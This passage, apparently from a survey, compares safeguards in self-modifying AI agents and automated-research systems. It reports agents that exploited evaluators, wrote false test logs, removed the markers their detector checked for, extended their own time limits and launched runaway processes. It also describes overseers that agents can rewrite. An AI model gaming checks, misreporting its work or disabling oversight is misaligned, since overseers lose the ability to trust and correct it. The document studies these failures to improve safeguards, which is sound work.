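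AlphaEvolve's database also has a unit for measuring complexity, which Sheth and colleagues' complexity budget lacked. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* explains that the system can use program length and code complexity to keep a varied set of programs. A developer could use the same measurements to set a crude cap on complexity with very little new code.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, reports limits on time and memory, and its developers learned some mathematics by reading one of its programs. ShinkaEvolve, one of several open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve, rejects candidates that are not novel enough, which keeps near-duplicates out of the search. This is a weaker safeguard than OMNI's filter because a program can be novel without being worthwhile. A candidate that deletes files it has no reason to touch would pass as novel if no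 earlier candidate had done so, and a later one with the same fault might be rejected only because it resembles the first.

### An overseer that the agent can rewrite

Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a 2024 system, falls between code search and self-modification. A meta-agent writes other agents, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to write better ones. According to Robeyns and colleagues, the meta-agent edits only a single function, in a small language for describing ways to prompt a model, and never edits itself. This narrows the search but does not replace a sandbox, because the system still has to run the new function.

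The Self-Improving Coding Agent removes both limits. The best agent so far looks through the archive, identifies an improvement and implements it, and it can change any part of its own Python code. In a run of 15 rounds that cost about $7,000, the agent's accuracy rose from 17 to 53 per cent on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software repairs.

Robeyns and colleagues gave the first agent an overseer, a separate language model that runs alongside it. By default, the overseer runs every 30 seconds and in response to certain events. It receives a summary of what the agent and its helpers have done, with long passages cut short, and judges whether the agent is stuck, behaving oddly or straying from its task. It can send the agent a message or, in serious cases, cancel the agent. A round of self-improvement can take about an hour, so the overseer may check it around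 120 times.

The overseer is the closest thing in these systems to the layered monitoring that Sheth and colleagues had recommended two months earlier, but it sends nothing to a person. Robeyns and colleagues introduce it mainly as a way to keep the agent on task and out of loops. It could also catch some harmful behaviour, but a command that deletes a folder can finish well within 30 seconds, and the summary could leave out a harmful line.

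A larger problem is that Robeyns and colleagues left the overseer open to self-improvement, along with the agent's tools. An agent can therefore rewrite or remove the component that supervises it. Whether such a change survives depends on the score that decides which agent makes the next edit. Write $s$ for accuracy, $c$ for the cost in dollars per problem and $t$ for the time in seconds. The score is

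$$U=0.5\,s+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right)+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right).$$

A hypothetical agent that solves half its problems, at $2 and 120 seconds per problem, scores 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60. If the overseer accounts for 40 cents of the cost, removing it raises the score to 0.61, the same gain as solving two more problems in every hundred. An overseer that prevents enough loops will make up for that 0.01 through higher accuracy, but one that only prevents harm will not, because the formula doesn't include harm.

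The other stated limits apply to benchmark problems. The system cancels an agent after 300 seconds and halves its score for that problem. The formula stops counting cost at $10. The methods section doesn't mention an isolated environment for the agent's shell commands.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with a test

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel Machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. That machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. No system in this comparison requires such a strict check before a change, and nobody can prove that a change to a real coding agent will be beneficial. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a new testing tool, which may help one model and hinder another. Their system makes the change first and then measures the result.

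Each run starts with one agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. A run lasts 80 rounds, each producing one new agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a run takes about two weeks, and the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best one.

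The Darwin Gödel Machine has no interestingness filter, although its first author, Jenny Zhang, also led the work on OMNI, and Clune is a senior author of both papers. The system stores every agent that compiles and can still edit code, a test that screens for broken agents, not harmful ones. On SWE-bench, 51.3 per cent of the new agents passed, or about 41 in a run of 80. An appendix mentions keeping only the most interesting agents as a possible future version.

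In their paper's section on safety, Zhang and colleagues report that they run all of the agents' work, including rewriting their own code, in isolated environments with strict time limits. This covers both steps at which a self-modifying agent can damage the host computer, and it is the strongest safeguard they list.

They also limit the scope of the changes. The agent modifies only its own Python code, and only to improve its results on coding benchmarks, while the language model stays the same. This limit describes the agent's assignment more than its abilities. They note that Python can express any computation, and the agent also has a shell. If it tried to do something outside its assignment, the sandbox would have to stop it. They envisage later agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but say they left this out because it would require a lot of computing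 and add complexity.

The archive also helps with safety because it records each agent's parent. If someone found a dangerous change, they could trace every later agent that inherited it. This partly offsets the risk of letting old agents become parents again, but only after someone notices the change.

The benchmark score doesn't measure safety. The paper warns that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as robustness, the loop could make agents worse in that respect with every generation. The safety section also warns that repeated changes could make the code too complicated for people to understand. It doesn't list a test for either problem among the safeguards.

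### A search procedure the agent cannot change

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive. An agent can make itself better at coding tasks, but it can't make itself the parent of every later agent or lower the standard for entering the archive. This restriction counts as a safeguard under the definition used in this comparison, regardless of why it was adopted.

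According to an appendix in the later version, the team kept the procedure fixed because its computing budget was limited and letting the procedure evolve could take exponentially more computation. The team also calls an editable procedure a promising direction, so this protection will probably disappear as computing gets cheaper.

A fixed procedure also protects only what it covers. In a side experiment on false reports of tool use, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers its evaluator checked for.

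Zhang and colleagues briefly suggest a better arrangement, in which an unmodifiable part of the system can evaluate the rest and halt it. The Self-Improving Coding Agent has a component that can halt the agent, but the agent can modify it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's unmodifiable component selects agents and does not stop them. Building a component that can halt the agent and that the agent can't modify would not have required any new technique.

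### What "human oversight" meant

According to the abstract, all experiments used precautions, for example "sandboxing, human oversight". An appendix in the later version states that the system evaluates proposed self-modifications "without any human intervention". Both statements can be true if they refer to different activities.

According to the safety section, the team actively monitored the agents' performance and code changes, and the archive made those changes traceable. The system could store a new agent and build on it before anyone had read its code, so human oversight meant later inspection, possibly with the option of stopping a run, rather than prior approval. The safety section doesn't specify how often anyone looked or what would have led them to intervene. This omission matters because the run lasted two weeks, the same length of time that the changed OpenClaw agent went unnoticed.

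A person could have approved every change in advance. Eighty changes at half an hour each take 40 hours to read, about half of one person's working time over the two weeks. The same arrangement would have been impossible for FunSearch, with its million programs. Delay would have been a bigger drawback than the reading time, because the run would have had to wait overnight and at weekends. A reviewer could also have missed a fault in a change that looked like ordinary tidying. Still, people can keep up with a system that produces fewer than six agents a day, so the usual objection that open-ended systems move too fast for them doesn't apply here.

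Older self-modifying programs depended much more on people. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its success relied on a user who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. The paper calls this a limitation and describes the field's main goal as controllable evolution with minimal or no human input. Human selection was a safeguard in the 2020 proposals, but people who build self-improving agents can see it as a part of the system that still needs to be automated.

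### The first version and the later one

The May 2025 version of *Darwin Gödel Machine* already contained the safety section and the reference to human oversight. The later version adds an ethics statement, further experiments and appendices on safety and future work. Only this new material acknowledges that evaluation involves no people and explains that the procedure was fixed for budgetary reasons. A reader of the first version could easily have taken "human oversight" to mean that people approved the changes.

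The ethics statement says that the agents had limited network access, that changes could be rolled back and that the team didn't deploy the agents. The safety section of the first version doesn't mention the network, but both versions report the same main results, so the limit was probably in place from the start. A safeguard that a paper doesn't mention may therefore still have been used. The agents must have had some network access if they reached their language models, including Anthropic's Claude, over the internet.

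In the new safety appendix, Zhang and colleagues are confident that their work "was never unsafe", but they add that scaled-up versions could be. They ask for more research and a wider discussion of what counts as safe AI. They also consider training models on human feedback or using models as judges of human preferences, but leave both to future research. The 2020 proposals already included a learned preference model.

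The paper cites Ecoffet and colleagues (2020) and a paper by Sheth and colleagues first released three months earlier, so its developers knew of the recommendations. One of them had also helped write the 2020 paper. They isolated the agents and monitored their changes. They didn't use a preference model or let people choose which agents later rounds would build on, although Sheth and colleagues had recommended this.

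### Self-modifying agents in 2026

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the original, the component that turned an agent's test results into instructions for what to improve was one of the few parts written by people that the agent couldn't change. In the new system, that component is part of the agent's editable code, so the agent can change how it makes changes.

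The other protections remain or become more specific. The agents run in Docker containers, a standard form of isolation, with a restricted workspace, no general access to the outside network, and limits on time, memory and computing. The team also released its logs of prompts, tool use, code changes and failures. It keeps the final test questions from the agents, which prevents the questions from leaking into the search. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agents can still exploit the tasks used to score them during the search.

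In the main experiments, people still write the procedures for selecting and evaluating agents. The Hyperagents paper gives safety and stable experiments as reasons, whereas the earlier paper gave only the budget. In preliminary tests, however, people already let the system improve how it selects parents, and the paper describes this as a direction for future work. People may therefore not keep control of the selection procedure any longer than they would have if the budget were still the only reason.

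This paper also claims that human oversight was "maintained throughout all experiments". Its main comparison outside coding covers five methods, each run five times for 100 rounds. If each round produced one agent, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, that makes 2,500 agents, and reading each for half an hour would take 1,250 hours. It is hard to believe that people read every change, though the team may well have watched the runs. Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems may evolve faster than people can audit them, and that today's safeguards may become infeasible.

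Some of the agents built a memory in which they recorded what had worked and why they were changing their approach. In one entry, an agent wrote that the latest version had begun to accept 94 per cent of the papers it reviewed, and that an earlier change had overcorrected. Such notes could help an auditor, since they are quicker to read than code. But they are the agent's own account of its work, so they have the same weakness as The AI Scientist's papers.

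*Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) describes isolated containers with no network access and read-only access to the host's files, which it presents as the safety protocol of earlier agents of this type. New teams now adopt containment from earlier ones. The paper states that the team added no dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents, and it calls for a new review before anyone gives them access to production systems or writable storage outside controlled containers.

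The agent in *Ouroboros* (2026), also from August, has more contact with the world. One long-running version, named Hope, dealt with people for months through seven communication channels. Bugs, failures and feedback from people led to changes in its core code, which were reviewed before they took effect. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no such step. In its discussion of limitations, *Ouroboros* refers to language models as reviewers and notes that they can share the agent's blind spots. Two reviewers that each miss one bad change in ten would both miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated, but the second adds nothing if it misses the same changes as the first. The system also has a mode that gives the models less text to read and skips the review of a change's effect on the whole codebase.

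The October paper *Infinity Machine* (2026) goes further than the others in building safeguards into code the agent can't reach. Every agent and scorer runs in a fresh container with the network off by default. The containers never include the scoring code, hidden test data or passwords, and the system scores solutions in a separate sandbox instead of relying on the agent's report. Spending caps stop an agent that becomes too expensive, and people can roll back any generation.

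Two of its measures require review before the system acts. In one, the system holds a change for review before activating it if the change raises the score by more than a set threshold. This resembles Hughes and colleagues' suggestion that systems flag unexpected results, and it suits a search in which a sudden jump may mean that the agent has found a flaw in the test. It won't catch an exploit that raises the score gradually. With a threshold of ten points, an agent could gain 40 points in eight steps of five without review.

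The system's code also keeps proposed evaluators inactive until a person approves them, which is prior approval in the full sense. Requiring a person here is sensible because a bad evaluator affects every later agent. The requirement doesn't apply in autonomous mode, so the users who most want to run the system unattended lose this protection. *Infinity Machine* reports that agents could exploit two of the operator's own evaluators for a full round before anyone fixed them, which suggests that evaluators need review even when people write them.

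The systems in these four papers kept or added many protections, but the protections vary by paper. Three use containers and network limits, with tighter settings than the 2025 papers describe. Two require review before a change takes effect, though one relies on language models for this and the other lets users turn off human approval of evaluators. *Hyperagents* reduced the parts that an agent can't edit, while *Infinity Machine* expanded them. All of this evidence has the grade "reported".

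In the table, a dash marks a point left open.

| System | Prior approval | Later inspection | Sandbox | Check for harm | Quality or novelty check | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch (2023) | – | Authors studied a successful program | Time and memory limits | – | Evaluator's score | Readable programs |
| ADAS (2024) | – | – | – | – | Benchmark score | Agents written as code |
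| Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) | None, the loop is automatic | – | Time limit per problem | Overseer can cancel odd behaviour, but the agent can edit it | Accuracy, cost and time | Readable code and event records |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | None, evaluation is automatic | Authors monitored results and code changes | Isolated environments, time limits, limited network access | Not part of the score | Benchmark score, and the agent must still edit code | Readable code with a traceable history |
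| AlphaEvolve (2025) | – | Experts adjusted evaluators after seeing results | – | – | User's evaluator, with only top-ranked correct programs stored | Readable programs |
| ShinkaEvolve (2025) | – | – | – | – | Novelty filter and evaluator | Readable programs |
| Hyperagents (2026) | – | Human oversight of an unspecified kind, with released logs | Docker containers, no general outside network, resource limits | – | Benchmark scores | Readable code, logs and agents' notes |
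| Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) | – | – | Containers, no network, read-only access to host files | No dedicated safety audit | – | – |
| Ouroboros (2026) | Language models review core changes, any human role left open | – | – | – | Review of core changes | – |
| Infinity Machine (2026) | People approve new evaluators, except in autonomous mode | People can roll back any generation | Fresh containers, network off by default, spending caps | Unusually large gains held for review | Separate scoring on hidden data | – |

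## What released code, reported failures and outside reviews show

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from papers by the people who built the systems. Released code, publicly reported failures and outside reviews confirm or correct those papers in several places.

### What five code releases contain

Most code releases open with a README, a page that explains how to install and run the program. It shows what users get if they follow the standard steps. It doesn't describe every file, so a safeguard it leaves out could still be in the code.

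Of the five releases compared here, FunSearch's is the strictest about isolation, even though it contains no working sandbox. Romera-Paredes and colleagues published the code that manages the search, but left out the language model, the sandbox and the software for running the search on many machines at once. The evaluator has a placeholder for the sandbox, which stops the program with an error message about the need to provide a sandbox for untrusted code. Nobody can run the search without replacing this placeholder.

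The code cannot check the replacement, so a user could write a few lines that run each program directly on the computer, and the search would still start. The default limit of 30 seconds per run also depends on the user, because the evaluator only passes the limit to the sandbox, which has to enforce it.

The FunSearch paper mentions only time and memory limits, but the README for the released code lists a sandbox among the omitted parts, so DeepMind presumably had one. The released evaluator also rejects any program that calls an earlier version of itself. This makes human review easier, because a reviewer can read each stored program on its own. In Voyager's library, later skills call earlier ones, so a reviewer has to read those too.

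A GitHub user named jonppe published an outside reimplementation, also called *FunSearch*, that supplies the missing part, so a single developer could evidently fill the gap. Its instructions include commands for running the program in a container that shares one data folder with the host computer. The example search also selects a sandbox type by name.

The AI Scientist's release leaves containment to users. Near the top of the README in a fork of the repository (another user's copy), Lu and colleagues warn about dangerous software packages, web access and programs that start other programs, and ask users to "containerize and restrict web access appropriately". The standard launch command runs the system directly on the user's machine.

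A section on containers near the bottom of the same page offers a community-contributed Docker image, stored in a folder called "experimental". Its command does not limit network access or storage, so a user who copies it follows only half of the caution. The command also gives the container write access to the templates folder, which holds the starting code for experiments. A faulty program could damage the files that the next run starts from.

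The README also weakens the novelty check by letting users who have trouble reaching Semantic Scholar skip the literature search. It lists templates from outside contributors, including one for modelling infectious diseases and one for quantum chemistry. Users had begun to move the system beyond machine learning, while its only check related to harm was a field in the review that follows the experiments. Both templates cover ordinary research subjects, and a disease model is a set of equations, not a laboratory procedure.

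ADAS, the 2024 system whose meta-agent writes other agents, has a simpler release. Under the README for *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), users install some Python packages, enter an OpenAI key and start the search. It doesn't mention a container. Hu and colleagues warn that the program executes untrusted code written by a model. They consider overtly malicious actions "highly unlikely" with the models they use, but add that the code may still act destructively and that anyone who uses the repository accepts the risk.

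Zhang and colleagues put almost the same warning in the README of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and it appears again in the 2026 release of Hyperagents. Lu and Clune co-wrote both the ADAS and Darwin Gödel Machine papers, so the team probably copied the text from one project to the next. The set-up steps did change, and users of the Darwin Gödel Machine must first check that Docker works on their computer.

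In their paper's ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues promise that the release will include "default sandboxing, guardrails, and clear documentation of intended use". The Docker requirement suggests that they kept the promise about sandboxing but doesn't prove it, because SWE-bench, the coding test that scores the agents, uses Docker to provide the particular software each problem needs. Users would therefore need Docker even if the agents rewrote their code outside a container. The README doesn't specify which steps run inside one, but the paper reports isolation for both rewriting and testing, so the released program most likely isolates both.

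The program that manages the search starts in an ordinary Python environment on the host. If Docker reports a permission error, the README suggests adding the user's account to the Docker group. On most machines, membership in that group amounts to administrator access, so any generated program that ran outside its container under that account could do serious damage. The release also links to the complete logs of the language models' output, so outsiders can inspect the experiments.

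Voyager has the least protection of the five. The README by Wang and colleagues describes no sandbox and gives no warning about generated code. Users install Voyager directly on their own computer, put their OpenAI key in the launch script and start the agent. The README specifies settings for a new Minecraft world, including "Peaceful" difficulty, at which monsters don't attack. That setting protects at most the game character, and only while it stays on.

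Voyager's released code includes one optional step for human review, though the paper doesn't present it that way. A user can name a task, such as crafting a diamond pickaxe, and have the program print a list of smaller goals. Wang and colleagues note that the list may be illogical and that the user can ask for another. The agent acts only when the user runs a further command, so the user can approve the plan first. The open-ended mode, in which the agent sets its own tasks, doesn't pause for approval.

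| Release | Isolation of generated code | Warning about generated code |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager (2023) | None in the installation steps | None in the README |
| FunSearch (2023) | Omitted, but the program stops until the user supplies it | Error message about untrusted code |
| The AI Scientist (2024) | Optional Docker image, which the standard command bypasses | Yes, with advice to use a container and restrict web access |
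| ADAS (2024) | None in the installation steps | Yes, and users accept the risk |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Docker required, probably for both rewriting and testing | Yes, and users accept the risk |

By the standard used in this comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine is the only system that probably shipped a sandbox. FunSearch's code instead raises an error that users have to deal with before the program will run, which is a good alternative for a team that doesn't want to maintain a sandbox. An error is more effective than a warning, which users can scroll past without reading. Adding such an error to The AI Scientist would have taken very little code.

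### Runaway programs in The AI Scientist's runs

Sakana AI, the Tokyo start-up behind The AI Scientist, disclosed that the system's light isolation had led to problems. It wrote in its announcement that the system sometimes modified and launched its own execution script. In one case the script called itself endlessly, according to Sakana AI passages quoted by the technology site Fudzilla. In another, an experiment reached its time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

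The Stack, a trade publication, adds that the system filled up storage and imported outside code. It also reports that the model "rebooted systems" and quotes experts who called its behaviour "chilling". The reboot claim is probably an exaggeration, because the quoted disclosures describe a script that restarted itself, not a computer restart.

The attempt to change the time limit can be explained by how The AI Scientist handles errors. After a failed run, its coding assistant receives the error message and edits the code until the error goes away. If the error is a timeout and the assistant can edit the file that contains the limit, it can remove the error by raising the limit. This explanation doesn't require a wish to escape control. The behaviour still matters, because a safeguard won't last long if it produces errors that the agent can remove by editing the safeguard.

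Ordinary isolation would have dealt with all these failures without anyone having to understand the generated code. A container can cap the number of processes and the amount of storage. A time limit works if a separate program enforces it and the agent can't edit that program. Cutting off the network after installation stops the agent from downloading more packages.

Human inspection is a poor substitute for a process cap because runaway programs multiply so fast. If each copy of a program starts one more copy every minute, one copy becomes 1,024 in ten minutes, and the computer will have stopped responding long before someone reads the logs the next morning. A cap of 50 processes would stop the growth in the sixth minute.

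The developers found and published these problems themselves, including two screenshots of the code. They described individual cases but gave no rate, so readers can't tell how often runs went wrong. Disclosure may have encouraged the Darwin Gödel Machine team, which shares members with this one, to isolate its agents, but nobody has documented that link. The main text of the AI Scientist-v2 paper still doesn't mention a sandbox.

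### High scores for unsolved problems

A sandbox would not have helped with two other failures, in which a system scored well without achieving the result the score was supposed to measure.

In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary code search meant to make programs for Nvidia's graphics processors run faster, and claimed large speed-ups. People outside the company then found a flaw in the evaluator that let some programs score well without valid results, and Sakana AI corrected its claims.

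An evaluator flaw does more harm in a search than in a single test. For example, a search might produce 1,000 programs in which real improvements at most double the speed, but five programs exploit a flaw and appear 50 times as fast. Those five are only 0.5 per cent of the candidates, but they take the top five places. If the archive favours high scores, later programs will descend from them. Checking the single best program would reveal the problem, whereas checking 20 programs at random would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of the five.

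The easiest safeguard would therefore have been to check the best results with a second, separately written test before publication. An automatic hold on unusually large gains, like the one *Infinity Machine* later described, would also have brought such programs to a person's attention. Outsiders could check the results afterwards because the company had published them in enough detail. They have no comparable way to test the scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres, since it runs on the company's own machines.

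Sakana AI's announcement of the Darwin Gödel Machine describes an agent that wrote a log of successful software tests it had never run. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later took it as evidence that its changes had passed the tests.

As an experiment, the developers wrote a score that measured such false reports and asked the system to improve it. In many cases the system proposed real fixes. In some, it interfered with the detection of false reports, even though the developers had explicitly told it not to. One agent that did this got a perfect score without solving the problem.

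The developers caught this by reviewing the record of changes, which is the clearest case among these systems of later inspection finding a problem. But they had designed the experiment to study false reports, so they were already looking for dishonest results, and they describe this instance as easy to detect. An exploit in the two-week main run that nobody was looking for would have been harder to find.

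Two other safeguards would have worked earlier. The detector could have been in a part of the system the agent couldn't change. The testing tool could also have kept its own log, outside the agent's reach, to compare with the agent's reports. The false test log is a more troubling example of readable output than The AI Scientist's misleading papers, because it misled the agent as well as its potential readers.

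The announcement mentions strict limits on web access, which makes it more likely that this safeguard was in place from the start. Sakana AI also writes there that its reviews found changes "focused solely on improving coding capabilities", while the paper uses "primarily". "Solely" is hard to reconcile with the case study in the same announcement, unless it refers only to the main runs.

| Failure | Who noticed it | What could have caught or limited it |
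|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist: runaway processes | Developers | Cap on the number of processes |
| The AI Scientist: full storage | Developers | Storage limit |
| The AI Scientist: attempt to extend a time limit | Developers | Limit enforced outside the editable files |
| AI CUDA Engineer: false speed-ups | Outsiders | Separate test of the best programs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: false record of software tests | Developers | Log kept by the testing tool |
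| Darwin Gödel Machine: perfect score without a solution | Developers, from the record of changes | Detector that the agent can't change |

All these failures come from systems that Sakana AI developed or helped to develop. Its systems may fail more often than others, but it is just as possible that the company publishes more. It released code and logs and wrote about its own mistakes, which let outsiders examine its systems. Known failures can prove that a safeguard was missing or inadequate. But an equally fragile system with private code would have no known failures, so their absence is weak evidence of safety.

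### An independent test of The AI Scientist

Enthusiastic accounts of The AI Scientist mostly relied on information from its developers. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) installed and ran the system for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. Baumgart, a third-year bachelor's student with good Python skills and basic knowledge of machine learning, did the practical work. Installation took about five hours.

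The system needed more than a prompt to start, so the team had to provide a research direction, a working experiment in a special format and examples of ideas. They chose to study the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Their experiment trained a simple recommendation algorithm on a standard set of film ratings. They supplied two ideas, and the system, running on GPT-4o, generated ten more.

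In the outside review, five of the twelve proposed experiments (42 per cent) failed because of coding errors. With so few experiments, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 15 and 72 per cent. The result supports the original paper, which reported that 49 per cent of GPT-4o's ideas that passed the novelty check never led to completed experiments.

Experiments that ran to completion were not always sound. One that was meant to save energy had higher reported accuracy but used more computing resources, so it failed to meet its goal. An evaluator that checks only whether the code ran and produced numbers would have accepted it.

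Beel and colleagues were more critical of the system's novelty check. They found that it compares ideas with the literature through simple keyword searches, and that it labelled several established ideas as new, including micro-batching, which splits the data for each training step into smaller portions. They don't give an error rate for the check, and ten generated ideas would be too few to estimate one well. But a check that misses a technique as familiar as micro-batching will probably miss more obscure ones too.

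The AI Scientist scores each idea and also labels it as novel or not. Beel and colleagues observed that only the label affects what happens next. The scores appeared arbitrary and had no visible effect. This comparison should therefore classify the version they tested as having a novelty check but no working interestingness filter, although someone who read only the system's paper could easily conclude otherwise.

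The finished papers had obvious faults, such as missing figures, repeated sections and, in one place, the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Several contained invented numerical results. The median paper cited five works, and only five of the 34 citations were from 2020 or later. Even so, Beel and colleagues think that many reviewers who only skimmed the papers would struggle to tell them from human work.

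Beel and colleagues also found that each round added only 8 per cent more characters to the system's experiments on average, which they take as a sign of limited adaptability. Such small additions also make safety review easier. A script of 10,000 characters would grow to about 14,700 after five rounds, adding a few pages. Growth in length undercounts the changes if the system also replaces old code, but reading them all would still be a modest task. Beel and colleagues put the human effort at about 3.5 hours per paper and the cost at $6 to $15, so a half-hour code review would increase the human time by about a seventh.

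Beel and colleagues' own repository included a definition file for a container, which they describe as a means of reproducing the experiments. The file also gave them a way to isolate the system. By early February 2025, other users had forked the original repository more than 1,300 times. A fork is only a copy, and many people who make one never run the program. But if 500 of these users had run it and nine in ten had followed the advice about containers, 50 installations would still have had almost no isolation.

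The test covered one research subject, one small dataset and one language model from May 2024, and it preceded The AI Scientist-v2 by two months. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how the same program would perform today. A better language model would not change the observation about unused scores, which concerns the program's design. Beel and colleagues evaluated research quality and did not set out to test whether the system could damage a computer or would pursue a harmful idea.

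### Indexes and surveys

The AI Agent Index catalogues deployed agents and records what their developers disclose. Across its editions, developers have published far more about what their agents can do than about safety testing. The gaps in the papers on open-ended systems therefore look fairly normal for the industry, but the index can't fill them because most of the agents it covers are products that carry out users' requests.

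An index of disclosures also can't establish what developers did in private. For example, an index based only on the FunSearch paper would have missed the sandbox.

Surveys of self-improving agents give some idea of how much attention researchers pay to safety. In their July 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues spend more than 20 pages on methods for improving agents. They cover open problems and safety considerations in a discussion chapter that starts on page 55, and the conclusion starts on page 57. The chapter's two headings are "Implications for System Design" and "Future Directions".

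They also compare their survey with three others, published between 2024 and 2026, on eight points, including the definition of an agent, the historical background, the source of the improvement signal, and evaluation methods. Safety is not one of the eight, although a general category for the outlook and open issues may include it. The page counts and table headings suggest that someone who learned the subject from these surveys would know much more about how agents improve than about how developers contain them. These are crude measures, though, and a survey can discuss a container wherever it describes the system that used one.

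Ren and colleagues distinguish between improving an agent by updating its language model and improving it by changing the prompts, memory, tools and code around the model. They describe the second kind of change as typically faster and easier to reverse. All the self-modifying agents in this comparison work that way, so their developers can restore an earlier version of the code. Doing so doesn't restore a file that the agent deleted in the meantime, so undoing changes works best together with a sandbox.

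The survey describes the success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber and others developed in the 1990s. A system with this algorithm automatically backtracks through its changes to itself and undoes those that have not led to faster long-term growth in reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive makes a similar reversal possible, but people have to decide whether to do it. The older algorithm uses only reward to evaluate changes, so it would have kept the agent that earned a perfect score by defeating its detector.

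## What experiments measured about safeguards and their costs

Papers and released code can show that a system had a safeguard, but finding out how well it worked takes an experiment. The usual design is an ablation, in which researchers run a system with and without one component and compare the results. An ablation of a safeguard would ideally count harmful outcomes, such as deleted files, in both sets of runs. The ablations of Voyager and OMNI instead measured items found and tasks learned. Four other studies come closer to measuring safety, though each covers only a small part of what researchers had proposed.

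### Components that help the search

Voyager discovered 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced six of its components, one at a time, and counted the items each version discovered.

Replacing Voyager's automatic curriculum with a random one cut the number of items it obtained by 93 per cent, which would leave about four. The random curriculum drew each task from a list of 101 items that Voyager had already obtained. Every task was therefore possible at some stage, but the agent could draw iron armour before it had a wooden pickaxe.

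Without the critic, the number of items fell by 73 per cent, to about 17. Some of this loss came from wasted rounds rather than faulty programs, because the agent used four rounds of code on every task, even when the first program worked. If each round counts towards the 160, the agent could attempt at most 40 tasks.

These results measure usefulness, because the score rises whenever the agent collects something new, regardless of what it destroys in the process. Voyager's collections included mutton, porkchops and rotten flesh, which come from killing animals and zombies. A critic that rejected unnecessary killing would probably have lowered the score. If Wang and colleagues had also recorded deaths and destroyed blocks, the same runs would have given some evidence about safety. They ran three trials of each method in the main comparison and don't separately report the number of trials for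 the ablations, so the percentages are rough.

The Voyager paper also tested a curriculum written by people, a fixed list of ten tasks that began with mining wood and ended with mining a diamond. It did worse than the automatic curriculum. This is only weak evidence that human control hurts performance, because the list was short and nobody adjusted it during the run. A fairer test would let GPT-4 propose tasks and have a person reject some of them.

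Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI's interestingness filter in a larger experiment. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, they mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and ran each method ten times in each world. The table shows the median number of tasks that the agent learned to complete at least 20 per cent of the time.

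| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and the filter | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The last two rows differ only in the filter, so comparing them isolates its effect on learning. A third experiment, in a simulated kitchen, had a bigger gap (13 tasks against 2), but its OMNI agent also got new tasks from GPT-4, while the other agent got random ones.

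In Crafter, the filter cut the weight of boring tasks to a thousandth, yet the agent learned more of them, about 68 compared with 46. The boring tasks were mostly repeats, such as collecting five pieces of wood, which an agent that is good at collecting wood can presumably do without much practice. An agent could similarly learn a dangerous skill from harmless tasks that resemble it, even if a filter against harm kept the agent from practising the dangerous skill itself.

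The experiment had no dangerous tasks to test this on. Zhang and colleagues even removed enemies and the need for food from Crafter so the agent could concentrate on gathering and crafting. A safety test would add interesting but hazardous tasks, then count how often each method chose them and how many the agent learned.

### Guided and unguided research

*Agent Laboratory* compared its system's autonomous mode with co-pilot mode, where a person reviews each phase. The system first wrote 15 papers alone, on five research questions with three language models. Ten doctoral students reviewed three papers each using the criteria of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and gave an average overall score of 3.8 out of 10. Researchers then guided the system through one paper on a topic of their own and one on a set question. Outside reviewers gave these papers an average of 4.38.

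The guided runs used o1-mini for almost everything, while the unguided average of 3.8 covers three models. This difference doesn't explain the guided runs' higher score, because o1-mini's unguided papers also averaged 3.8. It does explain part of the improvement on the separate "quality" criterion, which is 0.75 points when compared with the unguided papers from all three models but only 0.45 when compared with o1-mini's.

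The sample of guided papers was probably tiny. Every average for one group of them is a multiple of a quarter, as four ratings would produce, and two groups of four would make eight papers. Eight scores averaging 4.38 total 35, and eight averaging 3.8 total about 30, so two generous reviewers could account for most of the difference. The guided papers also scored well below 5.85, the average for papers NeurIPS accepted in 2024.

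People who guided the system rated its experiments 2.38 out of 5, while reviewers had given o1-mini's unguided experiments 3.2. From the guides' comments, the developers concluded that it was hard to make the agents carry out exactly what a person had in mind. When human review is used as a safeguard, a reviewer who sees something dangerous can refuse to continue, but sending the work back with instructions is less reliable if the agents don't follow them closely.

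The same study tested an automated reviewer, adapted from the one in The AI Scientist, on the 15 unguided papers. Its average score was 6.1, 2.3 points higher than the average from human reviewers and above the average for accepted papers. The original reviewer had been nearly as accurate as people on papers written by humans, but that accuracy evidently did not extend to papers written by a language model, which are the ones an automated scientist needs it to review.

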